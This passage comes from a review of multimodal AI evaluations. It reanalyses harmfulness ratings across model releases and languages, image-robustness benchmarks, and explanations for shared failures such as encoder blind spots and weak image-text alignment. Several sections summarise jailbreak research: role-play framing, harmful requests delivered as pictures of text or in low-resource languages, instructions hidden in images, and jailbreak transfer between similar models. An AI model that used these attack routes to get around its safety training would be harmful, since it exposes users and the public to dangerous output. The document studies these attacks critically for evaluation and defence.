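Every rater in a round scored all four models, so a rater who is strict about everything hardly affects the comparison between models. Comparing releases is harder because nobody rated both the old and the new ones. If the 12 later raters happened to be stricter, the newer models would look more harmful. On the formula's scale, the standard error is therefore about 0.23 for two models with different raters, compared with about 0.06 for two models with the same raters. Averaged over text and images, GPT's rise is 0.35 and Qwen's fall is 0.34, so either could be due to chance. Claude's rise (0.72) and Pixtral's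 fall (0.61) are clearer, although the calculation had not fully converged and all of these estimates are approximate.

### Three raters and a reported decline in safety

Even Claude's rise may reflect the choice of raters. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) tested the same four newer models with the same prompts in English and Spanish. Of the 12 people who rated the English answers, they kept nine whose ages and genders matched a panel in Mexico. By those nine people's ratings, 11.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers and 18.1% of GPT-5's were harmful, almost the same as for the older releases (10.7% and 19.2%).

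The 12 people appear to be the same as in the pooled analysis. If so, subtraction gives the rates for the three who were left out. Those three would have counted about 43% of Claude's answers and 52% of GPT-5's as harmful, and their ratings would account for nearly all of the reported rise in both families. They would also have judged Claude no safer than Qwen Omni (42%).

The mixed model could not correct for this, because it assigns each rater a single level of strictness across all AI models. These three raters seem to have been much stricter than the others about Claude and GPT in particular, perhaps because they saw mild harm in answers that the others considered safe. Automated judges can disagree in a similar way. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave identical text answers to eight automated judges, and two of them reached opposite conclusions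 about which of two Llama models was more vulnerable.

Ford and colleagues conclude that success rates fell in three of the four families. But their figures for the newer models combine English and Spanish, while those for the older models cover only English. In English alone, with the nine raters, Pixtral fell from 62.4% to 50.5% and Qwen from 38.6% to 31.2%, while GPT and Claude hardly changed. The families again rank in the same order.

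### How far refusals explain the order

The ratings table in the pooled analysis does not support its explanation that Claude did well because it refused often, which can lower a model's harm score. Raters separately marked "default refusals", in which a model declined to engage at all. These made up 63% of the ratings for GPT-4o, 40% for Qwen Omni and 31% for Qwen VL Plus, but only 13% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and about 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

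The next table leaves these refusals out and shows how many of the remaining ratings were above 1.

| Family | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 12% | 19% |
| GPT | 52% | 27% |
| Qwen | 56% | 56% |
| Pixtral | 64% | 55% |

Default refusals explain much of GPT-4o's low overall rate of harmful answers. GPT-5 almost never gave default refusals (0.4%), yet it gave harmful answers much less often than GPT-4o did when GPT-4o engaged with the prompt. Default refusals also explain Qwen Omni's advantage over Pixtral Large, since the two are about equal without them. Claude remains the safest family, by a wide margin among the older releases and a smaller one among the newer releases.

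Each model refused different prompts, so the prompts left in this comparison are not equally difficult for all of them. The refusal label covers only complete refusals, so an answer that declines and explains why, or offers something safer, probably counted as harmless. Claude may therefore have refused more often than the table of ratings shows, but its lead cannot be due to the default refusals that raters marked.

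### The same prompts in Spanish

In the Spanish half of Ford and colleagues' study, two native speakers translated all 363 scenarios into Mexican Spanish and a third checked the translations. The models answered in Spanish, and nine Mexican raters scored the answers. They and the nine American raters gave 52,272 ratings in total.

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
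| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |

The ranking changed in Spanish, where GPT-5 was level with Claude and Qwen Omni replaced Pixtral Large as the most vulnerable model. Claude and GPT-5 were still much safer than the other two.

The evidence that Pixtral's large disadvantage in English disappears in Spanish is stronger than the evidence that Qwen is actually worse in Spanish. Ford and colleagues estimate that the odds of a more harmful rating in Spanish were 1.29 times as high for Qwen as for Pixtral, with a narrow interval of 1.19 to 1.39. But their method treats the nine ratings of each answer as largely separate evidence, and each model gave only 726 answers. If each answer counts once, the difference of 3.6 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 8 points, although comparing the models prompt by prompt could narrow it.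 In English, Pixtral was worse by 19 points, so the change between languages is far too large to be chance.

Ford and colleagues point out that if the Mexican panel had been more lenient in general, it would have lowered every model's score without changing their order. But a panel can also be more lenient about one model's style of answer, as the three strict American raters show. No bilingual rater scored answers in both languages, so some of the change could come from the raters.

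Role-play attacks were also less effective in Spanish, while harmful pictures with harmless captions were somewhat more effective. Ford and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models sensitive to persuasive framing mainly in English. This is speculative, since they could not examine the models' training, and one might expect weaker safety training in Spanish to make role-play more effective there. The translated prompts may have been less persuasive. Either way, a test with more role-play and fewer harmful pictures could produce a different ranking of the models.

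Derner and Batistič (*Beyond Words*, 2025) found larger reversals with three other models and seven languages. They sent each harmful request as typed text or as a picture of the same text, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The table shows attack success rates for English and Valencian without an added jailbreak.

| Model | English, typed | English, picture | Valencian, typed | Valencian, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
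| GPT-4.1 mini | 1% | 5% | 1% | 32% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 2% | 3% | 5% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11% | 4% | 3% | 6% |

GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest rate, or tied for it, in all seven languages when requests were typed, but the highest rate in five of them when requests were pictures. Llama 4 Scout was the most vulnerable of the three models to typed English and the least vulnerable to pictures of Valencian text. The differences between the models on English pictures are too small to mean much, but the gap on Valencian pictures, from 6% to 32%, is large enough to be meaningful.

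Most of the translations were done by machine, and Derner and Batistič checked only a sample of them and of the verdicts. A poor translation could make a request look harmless or an answer hard to judge. Poor translation would not easily explain why GPT-4.1 mini did so much worse than the other two models on the Valencian pictures, because all three received identical inputs.

### Ordinary damage to images

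Rankings on perception may also depend on picture quality. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) compared nine open models from four families on two multiple-choice tests, MMBench and MMMU-Pro. It damaged the images with blur, noise, simulated weather, compression, distortion and other changes, in 133 settings. When the picture was removed entirely, the models lost 47 points on average on MMBench, so that test depends heavily on seeing the picture. They lost only 12 points on MMMU-Pro, which consists of university-level questions.

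Saxena and colleagues counted a failure as severe when a setting lowered a model's accuracy to below 90% of its accuracy on clean images. The table gives the share of settings that caused severe failures, with model sizes in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| Family and sizes | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (4, 8, 30) | 3.8%, 5.3%, 3.8% | 3.8%, 7.5%, 12.8% |
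| Molmo2 (4, 8) | 4.5%, 4.5% | 3.8%, 5.3% |
| InternVL3.5 (4, 8, 14) | 9.8%, 8.3%, 9.0% | 14.3%, 16.5%, 9.0% |
| Gemma 3 (12) | 8.3% | 27.1% |

On MMBench, a model's family matters more than its size. The smallest Qwen model had fewer than half as many severe failures as the largest InternVL model. The families were also sensitive to different image distortions. Heavy noise lowered Gemma's accuracy by 12.9 points and Qwen's by 5.1, while heavy pixelation lowered InternVL's by 13.0 points and Qwen's by 6.1. Gemma's results come from a single model, though, so they may not hold for the rest of its family.

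The families differed mainly in how they handled moderate damage. The most harmful settings were much the same for every model, and the worst one lowered each model's MMBench accuracy by 26 to 34 points. How bad the damage looks to a person was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. A mild frosted-glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while a strong reduction in brightness lowered it by 1.6.

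The nine models rank in a fairly similar order by severe-failure rate on both tests, with a rank correlation of 0.60 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because on MMMU-Pro a drop of 3 or 4 points already counts as severe and the sample had only 532 questions. The rate for Qwen models also rose with model size on that test, perhaps because the larger ones gained more from the pictures, so their scores could fall further.

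The ranking is much less stable under another common measure, which divides a model's total errors on damaged images by those of a reference model. The rank correlation between the two tests is then only about 0.2, and InternVL3.5-14B comes seventh on MMBench but first on MMMU-Pro. This measure favors models that are more accurate on undamaged images, even if damage affects them as much as the others, and InternVL3.5-14B had the best score on undamaged MMMU-Pro images.

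### Safety, hallucination and altered images

*MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests ten models that read images, and its results can be used to check whether a model that does well on safety is also reliable in other ways. The safety test measures how often a model gives harmful answers to requests involving pictures. The hallucination test asks about objects, numbers, colours, positions and actions, often with distracting or misleading additions. The adversarial test uses images that the researchers altered to mislead other models.

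| Model | Harmful answers | Accuracy on hallucination test | Accuracy on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 1.4% | 42.2% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 8.9% | 44.6% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3.2 | 16.1% | 44.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.3% | 35.0% | 83.4% |
| Nova Pro | 26.0% | 46.9% | 87.2% |
| Nova Lite | 27.6% | 45.6% | 87.9% |
| InternVL2 | 42.3% | 34.8% | 84.9% |
| Mini-InternVL | 43.9% | 31.3% | 85.1% |
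| CogVLM | 57.9% | 35.1% | 86.5% |
| LLaVA | 62.1% | 31.4% | 70.0% |

A different model leads each column. Safety scores have a rank correlation of 0.55 with hallucination scores and 0.30 with adversarial scores. CogVLM gave harmful answers more than half the time but did better than GPT-4V on adversarial images. With only ten models, these estimates are imprecise, and the true value of the 0.55 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9. The results suggest that safer models are often somewhat better at the other tasks, but a model's safety score is a poor substitute for testing it on those tasks.

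The adversarial scores for Amazon's two Nova models differ from the published ones. Xu and colleagues weighted the three parts of the test by number of images for the other eight models, but equally for the Nova models. Equal weighting lowered the Nova averages by about 8 points because the hardest part has the fewest images. The table weights the parts by number of images for all ten models, which moves Nova Lite from eighth place to second and raises the rank correlation between the hallucination and adversarial tests from −0.08 to 0.66.

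Nova Pro's lead on the hallucination test is also fragile. It comes from one of the six parts, which adds misleading context to the question. The two Nova models scored 71% and 80% on that part, while no other model scored above 52%. Without it, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 would both be ahead of Nova Pro. The choice of questions may also affect the ranking, because Xu and colleagues picked those that three other models did worst on.

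### What a ranking can be used for

A ranking is most useful for ruling models out. The gap between Claude and Pixtral was 52 points for the older releases, 39 for the newer ones with the nine English raters, and 21 in Spanish. A buyer who rejected Pixtral for a public chatbot because of the first result would have had no reason to change that decision after seeing the other two.

Smaller gaps do not justify such a choice. GPT-5 scored 7 points lower than Claude in English, but that gap disappeared in Spanish, and leaving out three raters changed GPT-5's score by more than 7 points. Even when the order of the models is stable, the size of a gap can depend on the standard of success, as it did in the consistency tests by Kelly and colleagues. A useful ranking therefore has to come from tests with the language, kind of input and standard of success that matter for the intended use.

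The measured rates apply only to the release and filters that the researchers tested. Even if the average stays the same after an update, the new release may be vulnerable to different attacks, as Claude Opus 4.7 was in *PHANTOM*. The ranking of model families may last longer. It held across one change of release in the Appen data, but one change among only four families is weak evidence that it will hold after the next. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the newer models in that study, so its rates are now mainly historical.

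Running the same prompts on each new release is a reasonable way to keep a ranking current, provided that developers have not trained on those prompts. The raters should also rescore some of the old answers, mixed in with the new ones. If the old answers also get worse scores than before, the raters have become stricter, and the new model may be no worse than the one it replaced.

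## Whether shared failures have a common cause

Different models fail on the same inputs more often than would be expected by chance, but the overlap alone is not enough to determine why. Researchers have proposed five main explanations, each of which attributes the shared failures to a different cause and implies a different remedy.

| Candidate cause | What happens in a failure | What should reduce it |
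|---|---|---|
| Reused vision encoders | The encoder's output lacks the necessary detail | A different encoder |
| Poor alignment of images and text | The encoder keeps the detail, but the language model cannot interpret it | A better connector, or more training on images paired with text |
| Unused visual information | The detail is readable inside the language model but does not affect the answer | Directing the model to the relevant part of the image |
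| Safety training mostly on text | The model refuses a harmful typed request but answers when the harm is in a picture | Safety training with pictures |
| Similar training data | Models built from different parts learn the same mistakes | Different training data |

More than one of these explanations could be true. Correlations rarely distinguish between them, so experiments that change one component at a time are much better evidence.

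### Tracing failures to a text encoder

The reused-encoder explanation grew out of research on systems that generate pictures from text. In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) built a program called MultiMon to find failures in CLIP's text encoder, which many such systems used. If an encoder produces almost the same numbers for two sentences with different meanings, a system that relies on it will probably get at least one of them wrong.

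MultiMon compares every pair of sentences in a large collection, such as image captions. Among the pairs that a separate text network encodes differently, it keeps the 150 that CLIP encodes most alike. One example is "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". A language model then reads the pairs and describes the patterns in them. GPT-4 found 14 patterns, including negation, numbers and spatial relations. Finally, a language model writes new pairs to fit each description, and the program checks whether CLIP confuses those as well. CLIP confused the new pairs at least half the time for 12 of the 14 patterns. Without the collected pairs, the language models could name only two of the 14.

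Two of the researchers then judged pictures from Midjourney and three versions of Stable Diffusion, without knowing which method had produced each pair of sentences. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with about 20% when the program started from random captions, so confusions in the encoder predict errors in the finished systems.

But many of the errors also occur without CLIP. The researchers tried 27 inputs from their paper's figures on DeepFloyd, which uses a text encoder called T5, and on DALL-E 3, which has its own undisclosed encoder. About 70% failed on each. Tong and colleagues suggest that the encoders share blind spots because of their training data. It is also possible that negation and exact numbers are hard for any image generator. When the researchers ran MultiMon on T5 itself, they found eight patterns, only two of which they list as unique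 to T5. One of those two, confusion about time, also appears among the patterns they found in CLIP.

### Pictures that CLIP confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) applied the same idea to image reading and produced MMVP, the benchmark that Basappa and colleagues later used on newer models. The researchers searched two large image collections for pairs that CLIP encodes as nearly identical (similarity above 0.95, where 1 means identical) but DINOv2 encodes as clearly different (below 0.6). DINOv2 is an encoder trained on images without captions. For each of 150 such pairs, they found a visible difference and wrote a question about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

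A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures. Guessing gives 25%, and a model that always gives the same answer to both pictures gets 0%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Among the models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than guessing on pairs.

GPT-4 identified the benchmark's nine categories by looking for patterns in the questions. The researchers then tested ten CLIP-type encoders by having them match pictures to short descriptions. The best one matched 39% of the pairs. Larger encoders and more training data clearly helped in only two categories, colour and condition. *Unveiling Glitches* (2024) later listed 14 patterns of failure in CLIP's image encoder, including confusing movement with stillness and missing facial expressions.

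LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP, tended to do badly in the same categories as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This fits the idea that they inherit its weaknesses. With only nine categories, though, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9. The models may also fail in the same categories because those categories are harder for any system. A stronger test would add equally easy questions about pictures that CLIP does tell apart.

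### What happens when the encoder changes

The same study changed the encoder in LLaVA and retrained the model. The table shows the share of MMVP pairs that each version got right and its score on an instruction-following test.

| Model and encoder | MMVP | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, CLIP | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| LLaVA, CLIP with higher resolution | 6.0% | 81.4 |
| LLaVA, blend of 25% CLIP and 75% DINOv2 | 18.7% | 75.8 |
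| LLaVA, DINOv2 only | 13.4% | 68.5 |
| LLaVA, separate tokens from both encoders | 16.7% | 82.8 |
| LLaVA 1.5, CLIP with higher resolution | 24.7% | 84.7 |
| LLaVA 1.5, separate tokens from both encoders | 28.0% | 82.7 |

Adding DINOv2 helped, so the encoder does contribute to the failures. But completely replacing CLIP with DINOv2 fixed only about 8% of the pairs, even though the researchers had chosen pairs that DINOv2 encodes differently. DINOv2 may encode a difference other than the one in the question, or LLaVA may be unable to interpret DINOv2's output.

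The largest improvement in the table, almost 19 points from LLaVA to LLaVA 1.5, came with the same CLIP encoder and resolution. The changes included a newer language model and more varied training data, so some of the necessary information must already have been in CLIP's output. MMVP's search for confusing pairs compares one summary of each whole picture, but LLaVA receives a separate token for each patch, so a detail missing from the summary can still reach the language model.

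*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) offers similar evidence. LLaVA models classified pictures much more accurately than CLIP-type models with the same encoders, in some cases by over 20%, when the possible answers were hard for the CLIP-type models to tell apart. Part of that gain may come from using answers that were hard for CLIP in particular. Attempts to repair the encoder have had small effects. In *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025), training three CLIP encoders to represent pictures more like DINOv2 does raised their scores on the matching test by 2 to 3 points, or three to four more pairs out of 135.

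These experiments measured how often individual models fail, not whether two models fail on the same inputs. To test this, researchers could combine two encoders, A and B, with two language models, 1 and 2, and train all four combinations the same way. They could then compare how strongly the models' errors correlate, after adjusting for accuracy. If the encoder causes shared failures, the errors of A1 and A2 should correlate more than those of A1 and B2. If the language model causes them, the errors of A1 and B1 should correlate more than those of A1 and B2. Yang, Tang and colleagues paired many encoders with each language model, and the models they trained would suit this comparison well.

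### Poor alignment between images and text

In *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the faulty component in 21 models. The models had to name simple objects as the objects' position, size, angle or background changed. The best model, GPT-4o, chose correctly from 90 kinds of object only 27% to 32% of the time. Oddly, models recognised objects better near the edges of a picture than in the centre.

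To find where the information went missing, Fan and colleagues compared the visual features before and after the connector. They also translated the connector's output into the nearest words in the language model's vocabulary, and gave language models the same scenes as text to see whether they could manage without vision. They conclude that the main weakness is poor alignment between the visual features and the language model. After also training on synthetic data, they blame the architecture rather than a lack of data. That claim is stronger than the experiment supports, because the experiment rules out only a lack of the kinds of data they tried.

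Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (October 2026) that the mismatch will persist however large models become, because pictures and captions contain different information. In one example, the captions of two photographs of small birds have a similarity of 0.97, but the photographs have a similarity of −0.06. Across a large set of captioned photographs, similarity scores from a vision model and a text model differed 3.3 times as much as scores from two text models, while scores from two vision models differed only 1.3 times as much.

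The mathematical part of the argument concerns linear maps, the simplest kind of connector. Let *v*ᵢ be the numbers that represent concept *i* in one model and *w*ᵢ those that represent it in the other. A linear map that turns every *v*ᵢ into *w*ᵢ exists only if, for any weights *a*ᵢ,

Σ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ = 0 implies Σ *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢ = 0

If "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in the first model, for example, the same must hold in the second. Gideoni and colleagues tested this with 15,455 analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman." Text models ranked the right answer among their top ten more than 75% of the time, while vision models did so less than 45% of the time. Many of the analogies concern countries or abstract words, which pictures convey poorly.

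The condition also applies in only one direction. A connector maps images to text, and a relation that exists in text but not in images doesn't prevent this. The analogy results are therefore evidence against a linear map from text to images, which is the opposite direction from the one a multimodal model needs.

Their training experiment is more convincing. They built a version of LLaVA 1.5 with an encoder that had never learned from captions, and removed 15 concepts, such as zebra and pizza, from the paired images and text, five at a time. The encoder could still classify zebras, and the language model could still describe them. Yet one combined model called a zebra a giraffe, and overall the models named the missing concepts in only 21.5% of pictures, compared with 87.3% after training on the full data.

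Since only the paired data changed, this shows that a gap in such data can cause a failure that neither component has on its own. The failure may not be hard to fix. In an earlier run, the filter missed about 20 examples with the spelling "tooth brush", and the model recognised toothbrushes much more often. A shortage of paired examples could plausibly explain why a model misses an unusual object, but it is a less plausible explanation for miscounting mugs.

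Gideoni and colleagues also trained 37 LLaVA models that differed only in their encoders. Models whose encoders were better aligned with the language model did better on four tests of visual failures, including MMVP, but alignment had little relation to scores on two reasoning tests. The encoders differed in everything they had learned, not just in alignment, so other differences could explain the results. Also, 26 of the 37 were versions of standard encoders modified for jobs such as detecting watermarks, so they are not 37 independent cases. The researchers describe most of their evidence as circumstantial and say they have not shown that better alignment removes the failures.

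### Information that models encode but do not use

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura et al., October 2026) reached a different conclusion. The researchers asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. When a model gave a wrong answer, they checked whether the right answer was encoded inside the model.

A language model turns the numbers in its last layer into words, and researchers can apply the same step to earlier layers. The study's probe looks at the part of the picture that shows, for example, a red traffic light, and measures how many other colours rank below "red" at each layer. A simple classifier uses these scores to decide whether the model has encoded the colour. A separate check uses the model's attention to determine whether the model has located the traffic light. The image comes before the question in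 the input, so the colour information in the image tokens cannot have come from the question.

The probe found the necessary information in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because it makes mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower limit. They added noise to the object, weakening the information but leaving the object recognisable to a person, and ran the probe again. If *m* is the share of errors in which the probe finds nothing in the original picture and *m*′ the share in which it finds nothing after the noise, then

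share of errors with unused information ≥ 1 − *m*/*m*′

For LLaVA, *m* is 15.6%, and the published limit of 77.5% implies that *m*′ is about 69%. The limit for Qwen is 61.0%.

These limits assume that when the information is absent, the probe misses it at least as often as it does in the noisy pictures. That may not hold if the probe can infer a colour from the object. A model that encodes "banana" but no colour might still rank "yellow" highly. Some of the errors may also come from the labels. To simplify the answers, the researchers grouped "off white" with grey and "octagonal" with triangular, so a model that called an off-white plate white would be marked wrong. Finally, the probe receives the object's location, whereas the model has to find the object.

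They then increased the models' attention to the relevant part of the picture. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found the information and 12% of the other errors, but it also made nearly 5% of the right answers wrong. The difference between the two correction rates supports their explanation, but about three-quarters of the errors that should have been fixable remained. Blurring everything around the object barely helped, lowering LLaVA's error rate from 39.2% to 36.6%, so distraction by the background is probably not the main problem.

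### Where the two explanations conflict

Veikherman and colleagues examined models' errors and, in most cases, found the right word in the language model's representation of the picture. Poor alignment should make that word hard to find, so the result suggests that it did not cause most of these errors. On their account, a better encoder or connector would do little for these questions, and developers should improve how models use what they already encode.

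The studies tested different things, which explains part of the disagreement. Captions often mention colours, so models are trained on many examples that connect colours with words. The missing concepts in Gideoni and colleagues' experiment had almost no captions. Neither result is much evidence about counting, position or following a line, where models have the most trouble.

The depth at which researchers look may also matter. Fan and colleagues examined the connector's output before it reached the language model and found poor alignment. Veikherman and colleagues examined every layer of the language model and found that the information generally became easier to read in later layers. In Qwen, the evidence for colour rose sharply only near the final layers. If information becomes readable that late, the model may have few layers left to use it, and poor alignment at the start could explain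 why it goes unused. This is speculative, but it could be tested by running the probe on the 37 LLaVA models. If poor alignment instead means that information never arrives, the less aligned models should make more errors where the probe can't find the information.

### Whether attacks exploit features that models share

The best-known account of a common cause for failures on adversarial images comes from Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who proposed in 2019 that image classifiers rely on faint patterns that people do not notice but that help distinguish, for example, cats from dogs. An attacker who adds the faint pattern of a cat to a picture of a dog can mislead every classifier that has learned the pattern. In their main experiment, they altered pictures so that one classifier put them in a wrong category, labelled each picture with that category, and trained a new classifier on these pictures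 alone. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new classifier did much better than chance on ordinary pictures, so the alterations must have contained useful patterns.

This account predicts that attacks will transfer best between models that have learned similar things. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this prediction on 20 open language models with 10,329 jailbreak prompts. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the 100 others that a model represents most similarly. They then measured the similarity of two models by the Jaccard overlap of the models' lists.

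They then measured how well a jailbreak's average score on one model predicted whether it would get at least one harmful answer from another model in ten tries. The predictions were never poor when the two models were very similar. They varied for less similar pairs, but some of those pairs also shared many weaknesses, so models don't have to be very similar for jailbreaks to transfer between them.

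The relation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of them are successive versions of Llama 70B. Models from one family have similar training data and safety training, either of which could explain both the similarity and the transfer.

Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another from a different family, using only the other model's answers to harmless prompts. The two models became more similar, and jailbreaks built on the imitator worked better on the model it had imitated. This intervention is good evidence that similarity between models helps jailbreaks transfer, although imitation also copies style and wording. The experiment does not establish the researchers' conclusion that jailbreaks exploit a fundamental flaw in how models represent their inputs, because an attack could transfer between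 similar models whatever kind of flaw it exploits.

All 20 models process only text. The closest evidence for images comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that jailbreak images transferred between near-copies of a model but not between models that only had matching components. This also suggests that what models have learned matters more than which components they share.

### Safety training and shared architecture

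If mostly text-based safety training is a common cause of jailbreaks, harmful requests should succeed more often through pictures than through typed text. The results are mixed. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that several models readily refused harmful text but not neutral requests about pictures of harmful scenes, as this explanation predicts. In *MMJailBench*, however, putting the instruction into a picture made harmful answers less common on average. The two results are compatible if text-based safety training carries over to words in a picture but not to harm shown without words. Adding pictures of harmful scenes to a model's safety training would test the explanation directly, by showing whether the model then refuses requests about such scenes as readily as it refuses harmful text.

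The survey by Jain and colleagues makes the broader claim that many kinds of attack stem from weaknesses in the architecture and representations of multimodal models. For instance, encoders can inherit the weaknesses of the image classifiers they resemble, and a model that follows instructions may follow instructions an attacker has hidden in a picture. These are plausible explanations of how attacks enter a model, and the survey can help researchers choose which component to test.

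The survey is weaker as evidence of a common cause because it includes only multimodal models built around a language model, so it has no comparison group with a different design. It also leaves out failures that involve no attacker, so it cannot show whether ordinary perception errors have the same origin. A broadly similar architecture also cannot by itself explain why, in *PHANTOM*, disguised text usually succeeded on GPT-5.5 but almost never on Claude Opus 4.7.

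One way to test the claim is to attack models without a separate encoder, such as Gemma-4 12B. An attack that depends on a weakness of separate encoders should be less effective on them. The comparison would be imperfect because Harwath and colleagues found that Gemma's early layers do much the same job as an encoder.
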